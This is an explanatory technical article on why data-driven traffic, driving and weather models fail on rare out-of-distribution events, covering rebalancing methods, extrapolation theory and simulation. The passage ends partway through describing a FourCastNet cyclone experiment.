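# Why data-driven models fail on rare events outside their training data, and whether simulation can supply the missing cases

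## The problem and the ideas needed to follow it

A data-driven model is a predictor fitted to recorded examples rather than built from stated rules or physical laws. Engineers use such models to forecast traffic and steer automated cars, and weather services run them alongside older physics-based systems. The models work well in conditions that are common in the records, but they often do much worse in a rare crash, storm or breakdown, when people most need a good forecast. One proposed remedy is to simulate the cases missing from the records, either long before the event or while it is happening.

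A motorway model small enough to write on one line is enough to show how the failure comes about. It predicts the mean speed on one stretch of road five minutes ahead. Its inputs are the latest two one-minute speed readings from three places: the stretch itself (S), the road just upstream (U) and the road just downstream (D). The simplest version, which Peled, Kamalakar and colleagues (2020), in *QTIP*, fitted for a Danish motorway, is a weighted sum:

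predicted speed on S = a₁S₅ + a₂S₆ + b₁U₅ + b₂U₆ + c₁D₅ + c₂D₆

Here S₅ is the speed on S five minutes before the target minute, S₆ is the speed six minutes before it, and likewise for U and D. Fitting means choosing the six weights that minimize the total squared error over the recorded minutes. This works on ordinary days because the time of day, the weather and the amount of traffic hardly change in five minutes.

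Suppose traffic is moving at 95 km/h when, at 8:00, a lorry breaks down and blocks a lane. Within a few minutes the speed falls to 30 km/h. The predictions for 8:00 to 8:04 use readings from 7:59 or earlier, so the inputs look like those of any other morning and the model predicts a speed near 95. From 8:05 the inputs begin to include the jam, but they combine slow traffic on the stretch with fast traffic downstream, where the road has emptied. Ordinary traffic seldom produces this combination, and the fast downstream reading can keep the prediction too high. After a tow truck clears the lane at 8:30, the model continues to predict a jam for some minutes while traffic recovers, so its predictions are now too low.

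The delay at the start is a general difficulty, and *Incident-Guided Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds its whole forecasting task around it. Recent readings already reflect the effects of older incidents, but not those of an incident that has only just happened. Some incidents never have a clear effect. *CASTANET* (Kitahara, Shirakami and colleagues, 2026) shows two incidents from Tokyo, one followed by a steep fall in speed and a growing queue, the other by no clear change. A rule such as "subtract 60 km/h after a crash" would therefore fail about as badly as no rule.

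### Rare cases, new cases and changed relations

The training distribution is the mix of situations that the training examples come from, including how often each situation occurs. For the motorway model, it might be the weekday mornings of one summer. A case is out-of-sample if it is not among the training examples, so every real forecast is out-of-sample. A case is out-of-distribution if the training distribution never or almost never produces cases of that kind.

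Researchers define "out-of-distribution" differently. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, use it whenever the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes differs between training and use. This definition is very broad because the two distributions almost always differ, as Taschin, Lazraq and colleagues (2025) note in *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI*. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) reserves the term for inputs that differ significantly from the training data, and notes that some researchers require an entirely new class of object. The narrower sense is more useful for rare events because it distinguishes new events from those that are merely scarce.

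Road collisions show that an event can be rare without being out-of-distribution. Kitahara and colleagues found incidents in 0.01% of their Tokyo samples. *A Comprehensive Survey on Rare Event Prediction* (Shyalika, Wickramarachchi and Sheth, 2023) classes anything up to 1% as extremely rare, its rarest category, and the Tokyo rate is a hundredth of that limit. But a large road network still produces many incidents. The records that Fan and colleagues used for 2023 contain 14,687 in the Alameda region of California alone. Whether an event is out-of-distribution depends on the model's training data. A rear-end collision in Alameda tomorrow would be rare and out-of-sample, but not out-of-distribution for a model trained on those records, because they include many similar collisions. The same collision would be out-of-distribution for a model trained only on incident-free traffic.

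*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) measures this difference with a quantity called the ε-weight ratio. The ratio is the smallest value of an event's probability in training divided by its probability in use, taken over every event that makes up at least a share ε of the cases in use. If the ratio stays above zero, a guarantee on the model's error can still carry over from training to use. If lane blocks are 1% of the minutes in which operators consult the model and 0.01% of the training minutes, their quotient is 0.01, which is small but does not rule out a guarantee. For a block inside a tunnel that opened after the recording ended, the quotient is zero and the guarantee no longer holds. The paper acknowledges that most of the cases people care about in practice are of this kind.

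In weather, such cases are called gray swans, which *Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) defines as extreme events that are plausible but that nobody has observed. A hurricane can be physically possible and still be missing from the record because the record is short.

Distribution shift is any difference between the situations a model was trained on and those in which it is used. It has two main forms, and both occur in the motorway example. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and outcome stays the same. Holiday traffic might be heavier and slower than anything in the summer's data, while the current speed still predicts the speed five minutes later just as well. In concept shift, the relation itself changes. Taschin and colleagues describe this for traffic signals, where the same momentary observation can be followed by very different traffic over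 the next few minutes. The lorry at 8:00 causes concept shift because a reading of 95 km/h, which used to be followed by another of 95, is now followed by one of 30.

Some papers, including *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), use the term "concept drift" only when the distribution of inputs stays fixed. Under that definition, the minutes from 8:00 to 8:04 count as concept drift, but the minutes after 8:05 do not, because the inputs have also changed by then. Tamang and colleagues count both periods, and their wider definition suits incidents better.

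Covariate shift and concept shift need different remedies. More examples from the missing region can correct covariate shift. More of the old examples don't help with concept shift, because they all follow the old relation. Examples recorded or simulated under the new relation can address it, as can an extra input that distinguishes the two situations. For example, a model that receives the six speeds and whether the lane is blocked can learn one relation for open lanes and another for blocked ones. The apparent concept shift is then a shortage of examples with a blocked lane.

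Wang, Yong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Transportation*, measured how much such an input helps on Tokyo expressways. Without accident records, their model's mean absolute error (the average size of its errors, ignoring direction) was 6.39 in normal traffic and 10.97 during accidents. With the records, it was 6.37 and 8.98. The records therefore made almost no difference in normal traffic, but they reduced the gap between normal and accident conditions by about 43%. The remaining gap may be partly due to scarce examples and partly because disturbed traffic is harder for any model to predict.

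The root mean square error, a common alternative to the mean absolute error, is the square root of the average squared miss, so it gives large misses more weight. If a model is off by 3 km/h in nine minutes and by 40 km/h in the tenth, the mean absolute error is 6.7 km/h and the root mean square error is about 13 km/h. But neither measure is very informative about rare events when it is averaged over all samples. If the miss is 40 km/h in 0.01% of samples and 3 km/h in the rest, the root mean square error rises only from 3.00 to 3.03 km/h. Because a model can have an excellent overall score and still be useless in a crash, Kitahara and colleagues and Wang and colleagues score the incidents separately.

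### Two kinds of simulator

A simulator computes what happens next from rules that people have written down. The rules also apply to situations that nobody has recorded, so a simulator can produce a case that the data lack, although the result may be wrong.

A traffic microsimulator updates the speed and position of every vehicle at each small time step, using rules for how large a gap to leave, how hard to brake and when to change lanes. In one common rule, the gap a driver wants is a standstill distance plus the speed multiplied by a headway time. With a standstill distance of 3 metres and a headway time of 1 second, a driver at 90 km/h (25 metres per second) keeps a gap of 28 metres. To simulate the broken-down lorry, the user puts a stationary obstacle in a lane. The vehicles behind it brake or merge, those behind them brake in turn, and a queue grows upstream, even though the program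 has no rule about queues.

A scenario is one fully specified case for a simulator, and scenario parameters are the quantities that define it, such as the location of the block, the weather and the traffic demand. Other settings describe the drivers. Engineers calibrate these settings, tuning them until the simulated speeds and flows match measurements. Because incidents are rare, the measurements mostly describe ordinary traffic, so a good match is only indirect evidence that the simulated drivers behave realistically around a crash. Kitahara and colleagues observe that real traffic often violates the assumptions of traffic models, whether these follow single vehicles or treat traffic as a flow. The simulation-to-reality gap is the difference between what a simulator produces and what happens in the world.

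A physics-based weather model uses equations to calculate how the weather will change from its current state. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs one of the best known. Each forecast starts from an "analysis", the best available estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, ocean and land, which ECMWF makes by combining millions of observations with a recent short-range forecast. The model then uses equations for the motion of air to calculate the state a short time later, and repeats this step until the forecast reaches days ahead. Its grid points are about 9 km apart, too far to capture clouds and turbulence, so the model only approximates their effects on temperature, moisture and wind. The equations of motion still hold in a record storm, but it is less clear that the approximations do.

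The atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in the estimate of its current state grow. Forecasters therefore run an ensemble, a set of forecasts that differ in their starting conditions or random draws, to represent the uncertainty. ECMWF's medium-range ensemble has 50 members, and if ten of them show a storm reaching the coast, a forecaster may put the chance of that at roughly 20%. Traffic engineers can do the same by randomly varying the number of vehicles that arrive.

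A reanalysis combines observations with short forecasts for past dates to produce a complete and consistent reconstruction of past weather. ECMWF's ERA5 covers the globe hour by hour from January 1940 on a 31 km grid, with 137 levels up to a height of 80 km. ECMWF's *Reanalysis* (2026) notes that developers around the world have widely used ERA5 to train data-driven weather models, and that its successor, ERA6, is in production. According to the Climate Data Guide's *ERA5 atmospheric reanalysis*, observations dominate ERA5 in some places and periods, while in others it reflects the physics model more.

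ECMWF's data-driven model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System, has run alongside its physics-based model since February 2025. ECMWF trained the single-forecast version on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2022, fine-tuned it on more recent analyses, and starts each forecast from the physics-based system's analysis. The data-driven forecasts therefore depend on a physics-based simulator for both their training examples and their starting point.

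### Three ways to obtain the missing cases

The simplest way to get the missing cases is to wait for them to happen. This works for collisions in Alameda, provided that somebody records the incidents along with the speeds, but Wang and colleagues complain that most traffic data sets include only the flows. For extreme events, waiting is too slow. ECMWF trained its model on 44 years of ERA5 data, and a storm that strikes a given place once in 200 years on average has about an 80% chance of being absent from any record of that length. Waiting also means going through the event at least once without a model that can handle it.

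Offline simulation produces the cases before deployment. In *Spatiotemporal Forecasting of Incidents and Congestion with Implications for Sustainable Traffic Control*, Kinchen, Bai and colleagues (2025) used the open microsimulator SUMO to stage rear-end and intersection crashes on the Broadway corridor in New York. They paired each crash with a matching run without it and trained a traffic forecaster on the results. With no real-time deadline, the runs can take weeks. Engineers can also use them to train a surrogate, a fast learned model that reproduces the output of a slow simulator. But somebody has to choose the scenarios before knowing which one will occur.

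Online simulation runs the simulator during an event, using that event's current conditions. Weather services have long done this routinely, because every physics-based forecast starts from the latest estimate of the state of the atmosphere and so simulates the storm that is actually approaching. This is harder for road traffic, because news of a blocked lane has to arrive at once and the runs have to finish while a forecast is still useful.

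Peled and colleagues proposed online simulation for road incidents, based on an argument that can be tested against evidence. They argued that incidents vary in so many parameters that simulations run in advance can cover only a small part of the combinations, so a model trained on those simulations will necessarily underperform on some scenarios outside its training data. They concluded that predicting traffic during an incident requires simulating that particular incident once it has happened.

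The argument is weakest where it infers poor performance from missing coverage. A scenario that was never simulated is out-of-sample by definition, but it may lie between two simulated scenarios, and a model trained on those two may predict it quite well.

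## Why rare cases contribute little to training

An incident can be present in the training data and still have almost no effect on the fitted model. Fitting minimizes the average error over all recorded cases, so each kind of case counts in proportion to how often it occurs. Suppose a speed forecaster misses by 5 km/h in ordinary minutes (a squared error of 25) and by 20 km/h in the 1 minute in 10,000 that follows an incident (a squared error of 400). Its average squared error is

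0.9999 × 25 + 0.0001 × 400 = 24.9975 + 0.0400 = 25.0375

Predicting every incident perfectly would remove the 0.04 that incidents add to the average squared error, an improvement of about 0.16%. Reducing the model's error on ordinary cases from 5 km/h to 4.996 km/h would improve the average by the same amount. Training would not produce a change that removed the incident errors but added 0.005 km/h to the ordinary error, because that would make the average worse.

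This conflict arises when one set of weights has to fit both situations, as in the six-weight motorway model. A larger model with an input for blocked lanes could fit both. Suppose the model lacks that input, and that after a reading of 95 km/h the speed drops to 30 km/h once in 10,000 times and otherwise stays at 95 km/h. The single prediction with the smallest mean squared error is the mean, 94.9935 km/h, and the one with the smallest mean absolute error is the median, 95 km/h.

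In real traffic data, sudden changes in speed are too rare to have much effect on a forecaster's average error. *Adaptive Graph Pruning with Sudden-Events Evaluation for Traffic Prediction* (2025) compares two forecasters for motorways in the San Francisco Bay Area, one with connections between sensors and one without. Their errors differed by 0.33 mph on average, but by 2.44 mph when the speed was changing suddenly. Sudden changes made up about 0.3% of the samples, so they account for less than 0.01 mph of the 0.33 mph average difference.

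Not all of the error in rare conditions comes from giving them too little weight in training, however. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?*, tested three general-purpose forecasting models that had not been trained on the traffic data. On Bay Area roads, the models' forecasts were off by about 3 mph overall and 11 mph when traffic was between free flow and congestion. A simple lookup of what had followed the same speed at the same sensor did no better in those periods because, like the models, it could not predict whether traffic would break down or recover. Giving such cases more weight in training would not supply the information needed to make that prediction.

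### How many events a record contains

If an event has probability p in each sample, the chance that n independent samples do not include it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000, this chance is 90% with 1,000 samples, 37% with 10,000 and 5% with 30,000. Even when the dataset contains the event, neural networks usually train on small batches, and by the same formula about 97% of random batches of 256 samples would not include it.

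The same formula gives an upper limit on how common an unseen event could be. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons for n above 30, as a reminder that zero observed complications does not mean zero risk. For a 44-year weather record with no storm of a certain kind, the limit is about 7% a year, so the record cannot rule out a storm that comes once in 15 years on average.

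The rule works only if the samples are independent. Ten thousand consecutive minutes cover about a week of traffic, and if that week was dry, they contain little information about rain. The limit is also pessimistic, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such limits makes the result even more so. If none of 20 kinds of incident has occurred in 10,000 trips, adding their separate limits gives 60 in 10,000, while treating any of the 20 as a single event gives 3 in 10,000.

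Even when a record contains rare events, their number limits what a model can learn far more than the size of the record does. Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, proved this for logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of inputs into the probability of an event. As events become rarer and the data grow, the variance of the estimated weights shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of events, not the number of samples. In a simulation, the data grew a thousandfold, from 1,000 samples to a million, while the expected number of events grew eightfold, from 20 to 160. The mean squared error of the input's weight fell by a factor of about nine, close to the growth in events.

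*Do more observations bring more information in rare events?* (Huang, Wang and Zhu, 2025) reports the same pattern in tests of whether an input is related to an event. With the number of events fixed at 100, the chance of detecting a real relation levelled off well below 100% as the total number of observations rose from 200 to 2,000.

A model can still learn from ordinary cases if it has another task to learn from them. *A Patient World Model for Early Forecasting of Digital Health Campaign Outcomes* (2026) describes a model that predicts diagnoses, which occur in about 0.9% of the weeks for which it follows each person. By the paper's calculation, the diagnosis task supplies at most about 1% of the available training signal per week. The model therefore also predicts each person's state in the following week, which provides a signal every week. This helps the model represent patients well,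 but it adds no diagnoses to the training data.

### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, gave the problem its name and a theorem about how it affects neural networks. A network trains in many small steps. At each step, the training program computes a gradient for every sample in a batch, which is the direction and size of the parameter change that would most improve the result on that sample. It then averages them:

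all-sample estimate = (Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Yₙ) / n

Here Yᵢ is the gradient from sample i with respect to one parameter. The average is correct in expectation but varies from batch to batch. Its variance is that of a single gradient divided by n.

Liu and Feng then divide the samples into normal and critical ones, and write ρ for the critical share. They assume that the gradients of the normal samples contribute zero on average, because they point in different directions and cancel. All of the useful signal then comes from the critical samples, so replacing every normal gradient with zero leaves the expected result unchanged:

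critical-only estimate = (Y₁B₁ + Y₂B₂ + … + YₙBₙ) / n

where Bᵢ is 1 for a critical sample and 0 for a normal one. The theorem has three parts. Both estimates have the same expected value, μ. The variance of the critical-only estimate is never larger. And if the squared gradient is independent of whether a sample is critical, so that E[Y²B] = ρE[Y²], the variance of the critical-only estimate is at most ρ times that of the all-sample estimate. The proof of this last part takes one line:

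Var(YB) = ρE[Y²] − μ² ≤ ρ(E[Y²] − μ²) = ρVar(Y)

The inequality holds because ρ is at most 1. If one sample in a million is critical, the all-sample estimate has at least a million times the variance.

A toy example shows the size of the effect. Every normal gradient is +1 or −1 with equal chance, every critical gradient is +1, and one sample in a million is critical. The true average gradient is then 0.000001. Because the normal gradients cancel only roughly in any finite batch, the all-sample estimate needs about a trillion samples to reduce its typical random error to that size. The critical-only estimate needs about a million.

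But those million samples contain only one critical sample on average. The theorem compares two ways of averaging the same n ordinary draws, so it shows the gain from recognizing the critical samples but gives no method for finding or recognizing them. Liu and Feng acknowledge this difficulty and add that crashes alone would not be enough, because a car also has to learn from near misses, and the early part of a crash recording may not be critical. Collecting such data by driving is slow. Human drivers cover about 100 million miles per fatal crash, so by the 3/n rule a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its fatal crash rate is no worse than theirs.

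The factor of a million also depends on the independence assumption. Liu and Feng argue that this assumption holds approximately at the start of training, when the network's parameters are random. Later, the network fits the normal samples well and their gradients shrink, while those of the critical samples may stay large. If critical gradients are 100 times as large as normal ones, the variance ratio for a one-in-a-million share falls from a million to about 100. In a forecaster, the assumption that normal samples contribute nothing on average fails at the start of training, when the model still has to learn ordinary traffic from them, and holds better later. The theorem fits better where normal samples carry no information at any stage, as in Liu and Feng's own example of a program that learns to steer simulated vehicles into dangerous encounters with a car under test.

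Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, restate the result as a variance that grows exponentially with rarity. They define rarity as −log₁₀ρ, so a share ρ of one in a million has a rarity of 6. This exponential growth is therefore proportional to 1/ρ. They also note that the variance can become very large even if neither assumption holds exactly.

### Giving the recorded events more weight

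The most direct remedy is to multiply the error of each rare case by a weight. In the opening example, a weight of 10,000 raises the incidents' share of the total squared error from 0.16% to about 94%. Oversampling instead adds copies of the rare cases to the training data. If every incident appears 10,000 times, the total error is the same as with a weight of 10,000, and so is the best-fitting model.

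Copying rare cases adds no new variety. If a record contains three lane blocks, all in dry weather, a thousand copies of each still include no block in the rain. Copying also makes the model more likely to fit accidental details of those three cases. In *RaX-Crash* (2025), which predicts how severe the injuries in city crashes will be, fatal crashes made up less than 0.5% of the records. Random oversampling raised the share of fatal crashes that the model identified by 2 to 4 percentage points, but made its predictions of non-fatal injury slightly less precise because it overfitted the duplicates. Copying at random can also add noise. In Wang's analysis, giving each event a random number of extra copies, λ on average, multiplies the variance of the estimated weights by 1 + λ/(1 + λ)², which peaks at 1.25 when λ is 1.

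A widely used alternative, the Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique (SMOTE), creates new cases instead of copies. It places each new case at a random point on the line between a recorded rare case and one of its five nearest rare neighbours. From lane blocks lasting 10 and 40 minutes, it can produce one lasting 25 minutes, but not one lasting 90. A case generated between two real incidents may also be impossible in practice. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026), on injuries in automated-vehicle crashes, similarly argues that such methods improve the balance of the counts without necessarily representing the rare class any better.

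Whether SMOTE improves predictions depends largely on the model. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence for data in tables. In a benchmark of 104 data sets, SMOTE raised a decision tree's average area under the ROC curve, the chance that a model ranks a random event above a random non-event, from 0.812 to 0.881. Later studies found little or no gain with the stronger models now in common use, which the benchmark did not include. In the survey's own tests, random forests and gradient boosting, which combine many decision trees, ranked cases about as well without SMOTE as with it.

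Rebalancing also causes false alarms. In minutes when the motorway model cannot distinguish an incident from an ordinary morning, a weight of 10,000 on the rare outcome lowers the best single prediction from 94.99 km/h to about 62.5, halfway between 30 and 95. The model would then predict a serious slowdown in all those minutes, even when traffic was flowing at 95.

If a model outputs probabilities, making events w times as common in training multiplies their predicted odds by w. With w = 99, an event with a true probability of 1% gets a predicted probability of 50%. An alarm set to go off at 50% will then go off for such cases, and 99 out of 100 of those alarms will be false. Dividing the predicted odds by 99 corrects this, and so does raising the alarm threshold to 99%.

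*The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) measured the same trade-off in models that predicted whether ovarian tumours were malignant. About 20% of the tumours were. With the usual threshold of 50%, a model trained on the original data caught 31% of the malignant tumours and wrongly flagged 4% of the benign ones. Models trained on rebalanced data caught about 70% and wrongly flagged about a quarter. Lowering the original model's threshold to 19% gave nearly the same result as rebalancing, without inflating the predicted probabilities of malignancy.

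*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on ten clinical data sets with 605,842 patients. None of the three rebalancing methods systematically improved the models' ability to rank patients by risk, and all tended to make the predicted probabilities less reliable.

Researchers disagree about how easy it is to repair the probabilities after resampling. Liu (2026) found in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* that one rescaling step removed the damage on five data sets. Simply correcting the odds did not work for SMOTE, because SMOTE changes what the rare cases look like as well as how common they are. Intharah and colleagues cite simulations in which rescaling was not always enough. It seems safer to train on the original frequencies and move the decision threshold, unless the model is too limited to fit both common and rare cases.

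Reweighting can sometimes be done without labeling the rare events. *Closing the gap towards end-to-end autonomous vehicle system* (2019) describes a driving model that learns only from the samples with the largest errors in each batch. It handled rare events better but common ones somewhat worse. The samples with the largest errors may also include faulty readings and cases that nobody could have predicted.

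### Removing ordinary cases in stages

One can also remove ordinary cases instead of adding rare events. Wang found that in a simulation with 100,000 samples and about 400 events, keeping all of the events and a little over 10% of the other samples gave estimates almost as accurate as those from the full data.

Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, remove the easiest cases first, an approach they call densifying the data. They tested it on a simulated lunar lander whose data contained 12,600 non-events for every event:

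1. A scoring model learns to rank events above non-events. Discarding everything below a threshold removed 95.02% of the non-events and kept 99.27% of the events, which reduced the imbalance to about 630 to 1.
2. A classifier trains on all of the events and the non-events that remain. One half of the network receives balanced samples, and the other half receives samples at their natural frequencies. The two models together correctly identified 98.41% of the non-events.
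3. The last layers of the classifier train again, using only runs that ended in an event. This raised the figure to 99.06%, while the system caught 99.18% of the events.

At the original imbalance, the remaining 0.94% amounts to about 118 false alarms for every real event, even though these percentages look excellent. The figure after the second stage was about 200. On a simulated two-legged walker, with 15,600 non-events per event, the final system still produced about 1,300 false alarms per event. Liu and Feng put the limit of existing rebalancing methods at about 1,000 to 1 and the imbalance in driving at more than a million to one, so a method tested at around 10,000 to 1 exceeds that limit but is still far below the imbalance in driving.

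Densifying the data raises the share of rare events but not their number, and it is the number that limits how much information the data contains about them. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) proposes also using near misses, because they are more common than crashes and show where safe driving becomes unsafe. If near misses and crashes have similar causes, near misses can make estimates of crash risk more precise without any additional crashes.

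## What a model predicts when a case lies outside its training data

Reweighting can give three recorded lane blocks more influence on the model, but it can't help with a kind of case that was never recorded. The model still makes a prediction for such a case, and an example with one input shows where that prediction comes from.

Traffic engineers relate the density of traffic, in vehicles per kilometre, to its flow, in vehicles per hour. Suppose a detector on one lane has recorded only light traffic, with densities (k) of up to 20 vehicles per kilometre, all moving at 80 km/h. Two rules fit these records perfectly:

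World A: flow = 80k at every density

World B: flow = 80k up to a density of 25, and 20 × (125 − k) above it

In World B, traffic slows once the density passes 25 and stops at 125. At a density of 20, the flow is 1,600 in both worlds. At a density of 75, which might occur in the queue behind a broken-down lorry, the flow is 6,000 in World A and 1,000 in World B.

The records are the same in both worlds, so training produces the same model and the same prediction for a density of 75. Whatever that prediction is, it is off by at least 2,500 vehicles per hour in one of the two worlds. More records of light traffic would not help, because they would also be the same in both worlds.

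When a case lies outside the training data, a model's built-in assumptions determine its prediction. A straight line through the records predicts 6,000 vehicles an hour, while a model that repeats the outcome of the most similar recorded case predicts 1,600. Both have zero error on the training data. An engineer would reject the first prediction, because 6,000 vehicles an hour in one lane means a vehicle every 0.6 seconds, but that judgement relies on knowledge that isn't in the records.

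The same ambiguity exists between recorded cases, where it usually does less harm. Suppose the detector recorded only the densities 5, 10, 15 and 20. The curve 80k − 0.0003(k − 5)(k − 10)(k − 15)(k − 20) passes through all four points, as the straight line does. Between 5 and 20 the two differ by at most 0.2 vehicles per hour, but at 75 they differ by about 4,500. Assuming that the true curve is smooth therefore constrains the values between the records much more tightly than those beyond them. For the same reason, a model's prediction is much more reliable for a simulated scenario that lies between two others than for one that is more severe than both.

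### How much a shift can increase the error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived an upper limit on a model's error after a distribution shift. Their theory covers classifiers that answer yes or no, such as one that predicts whether traffic will be slower than 50 km/h in five minutes. The first version of the limit has three terms:

error in use ≤ error on the training distribution + d₁ + difference between the rules

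The error is the share of wrong answers. The second term, d₁, measures how much the inputs have changed. It is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the training distribution and the distribution in use assign to the same set of inputs. The third term is the share of inputs whose correct answer has changed, measured over the training inputs or the inputs in use, whichever gives the smaller figure.

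If dense traffic makes up 0.01% of the training minutes and 1% of the minutes in use, and nothing else differs, d₁ is about 0.02, so the share of wrong answers can rise by at most two percentage points. This limit applies to the average over all minutes, so a model could be wrong in every minute of dense traffic and still stay within it. If operators consult the model only in dense traffic, and the training data contain none, d₁ reaches its maximum of 2. The limit is then uninformative, because it allows a rise of 200 percentage points and the share of wrong answers can't exceed 100%.

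The second and third terms correspond to covariate shift and concept shift. In the first five minutes after the lorry breaks down, when the speed readings still look normal, d₁ is close to zero and the third term is close to its maximum of 1. An alarm for unusual inputs could detect the dense traffic, but not the first minutes of the breakdown.

Covariate shift and concept shift are hard to tell apart beyond the training data. The queue at a density of 75 can be called covariate shift, because World B has a single rule with a bend in it, or concept shift, because flow used to rise with density and now falls. No recorded case supports one description over the other. Assuming that the relation stays the same helps little when the records do not show what it is.

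The first version of the limit is also hard to use, because nobody can estimate d₁ accurately from a finite sample of arbitrary distributions. Ben-David and colleagues therefore derived a second version:

error in use ≤ error on the training distribution + ½D + 4√((2V ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m) + λ

- D measures how much the inputs have changed, but counts only changes that matter to the type of classifier in use: sets of inputs on which two such classifiers could disagree. Engineers can estimate it from inputs alone, without knowing the outcomes, by training another classifier to distinguish the old inputs from the new ones.
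- The square root allows for chance in that estimate. Here m is the number of inputs sampled from each distribution, V measures how flexible the type of classifier is, and δ is the accepted probability that the limit fails.
- λ is the smallest total error, training plus use, that any single classifier of this type can achieve. If it is large, no such classifier does well in both situations.

The square-root term alone can be substantial. For a classifier with six weights and a threshold (V = 7), 100,000 inputs from each distribution and 95% confidence, it is about 0.17. For rare events, few or no inputs from the new situation exist, so a sample that large is hard to get. λ depends on outcomes in that situation, so nobody can measure it before the event, and Ben-David and colleagues assume that it is small. A model may still do far better than the limit because its assumptions suit the new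 case, but the limit cannot show that they do.

A common correction for covariate shift gives each training example a weight equal to its probability in use divided by its probability in training. The justification is a simple identity, in which both sums run over all possible inputs x:

error in use = Σ p_use(x) × error(x) = Σ p_train(x) × [p_use(x) / p_train(x)] × error(x)

The last expression needs only training examples. An input that is 100 times as common in use as in training gets a weight of 100. If an input never occurs in training, however, the ratio has a zero denominator, and there is no example to weight. If 10% of the cases in use are of this kind, the weighted training error covers only the other 90%, so it can be zero while the model is wrong in one case out of ten.

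### How neural networks extrapolate

A neural network can represent far more rules than a straight line can, so one might expect it to avoid the straight line's mistake. Many networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Two such units are enough to represent World B exactly:

flow = 80 × max(0, k) − 100 × max(0, k − 25)

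The network can represent this rule, but training on densities up to 20 would not find it. At every recorded density, k − 25 is negative and the second unit outputs zero. Changing that unit's weight from −100 to any other number would not change the predictions at those densities, so the weight's gradient is zero and training leaves it at its random starting value.

A ReLU network's output eventually follows a straight line in any given direction from the origin, because far enough out each unit stays either on or off. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for very wide two-layer networks trained in very small steps, the slope approaches a constant and the difference shrinks in proportion to 1 divided by the distance from the origin. In the paper's experiments with ordinary networks, predictions became nearly linear almost immediately outside the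 training range, where straight lines accounted for more than 99% of the variation.

ReLU networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions, even when they fitted them well inside the training range. They could extrapolate linear functions only if the training data extended in every direction from the origin. When one input stayed fixed in training, or took only positive or only negative values, the errors were much larger. Ordinary linear regression needs less varied data because it cannot fit bends, whereas a network can bend wherever the data do not prevent it. Xu and colleagues connect this to misleading correlations. If every camel in a collection of photographs stands in a desert, the combination of a camel and grass is one of the directions missing from the training data.

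How well a network extrapolates a function also depends on its units and its depth. A network of tanh units, whose output levels off at both ends, extrapolated a tanh function well but not other functions. Networks with units that square their input extrapolated a quadratic function when they had two layers but failed with four, because the extra layers produce higher powers.

A more useful remedy is to build the right non-linear step into the network. For example, the shortest travel time to a junction can be found by adding, for each neighbouring junction, the shortest time to reach it and the time along the connecting road, then taking the smallest total. If the network's design already takes the minimum, the network only has to learn the sum, which is linear. Xu and colleagues found that graph networks designed this way predicted well on road networks larger than those in training and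 with road lengths outside the training range. However, someone must know the right step in advance or try many designs to find it. A simulator takes this approach much further because people write nearly all of its rules.

These results do not apply directly to weather models, which are much larger and combine other components, but an early experiment on a miniature version of the problem was discouraging. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes how Scher and Messori (2019) trained networks on the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations whose solutions are chaotic. A network trained on all of the system's typical states reproduced them almost perfectly. When the researchers removed one region of those states from the training data, the network performed very poorly in that region.

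### Removing the strongest cyclones from training

The same kind of removal experiment is possible with a full weather model, though it takes considerable computing. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran one in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They used FourCastNet, a data-driven model that predicts 20 atmospheric variables across the globe six hours ahead. Feeding each prediction back in as the next input extends the forecast to several days.

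The researchers started from ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015 and measured the strength of cyclones by the air pressure at sea level, which is lower in stronger storms. They made five training sets:

| Training set | What the researchers removed |
|---|---|
| Full | Nothing |
| No strong cyclones | Every sample with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, roughly Category 3 to 5, together with the two samples before it |
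| Random | The same number of samples, chosen at random from those without strong cyclones |
| No strong Pacific cyclones | Samples below 988 hPa in the tropical Western Pacific |
| No strong Atlantic cyclones | Samples below 988 hPa in the tropical North Atlantic |

The second set left out a quarter of the data. The random set left out the same amount and kept the same mix of seasons, so comparing the two separates the effect of missing storms from the effect of having less data. The team trained five models on each set, 25 in all, from different random starting weights. Each model took about a week on four processors, or roughly 700 processor-days in total.

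The test cases were 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. Sun and colleagues treat these as Category 5, although ERA5 understates storm intensity and more than 20 real storms reached Category 5 in those years. For each training set, five models each made 51 forecasts per storm from slightly different starting conditions, giving 5,100 forecasts for each starting phase.

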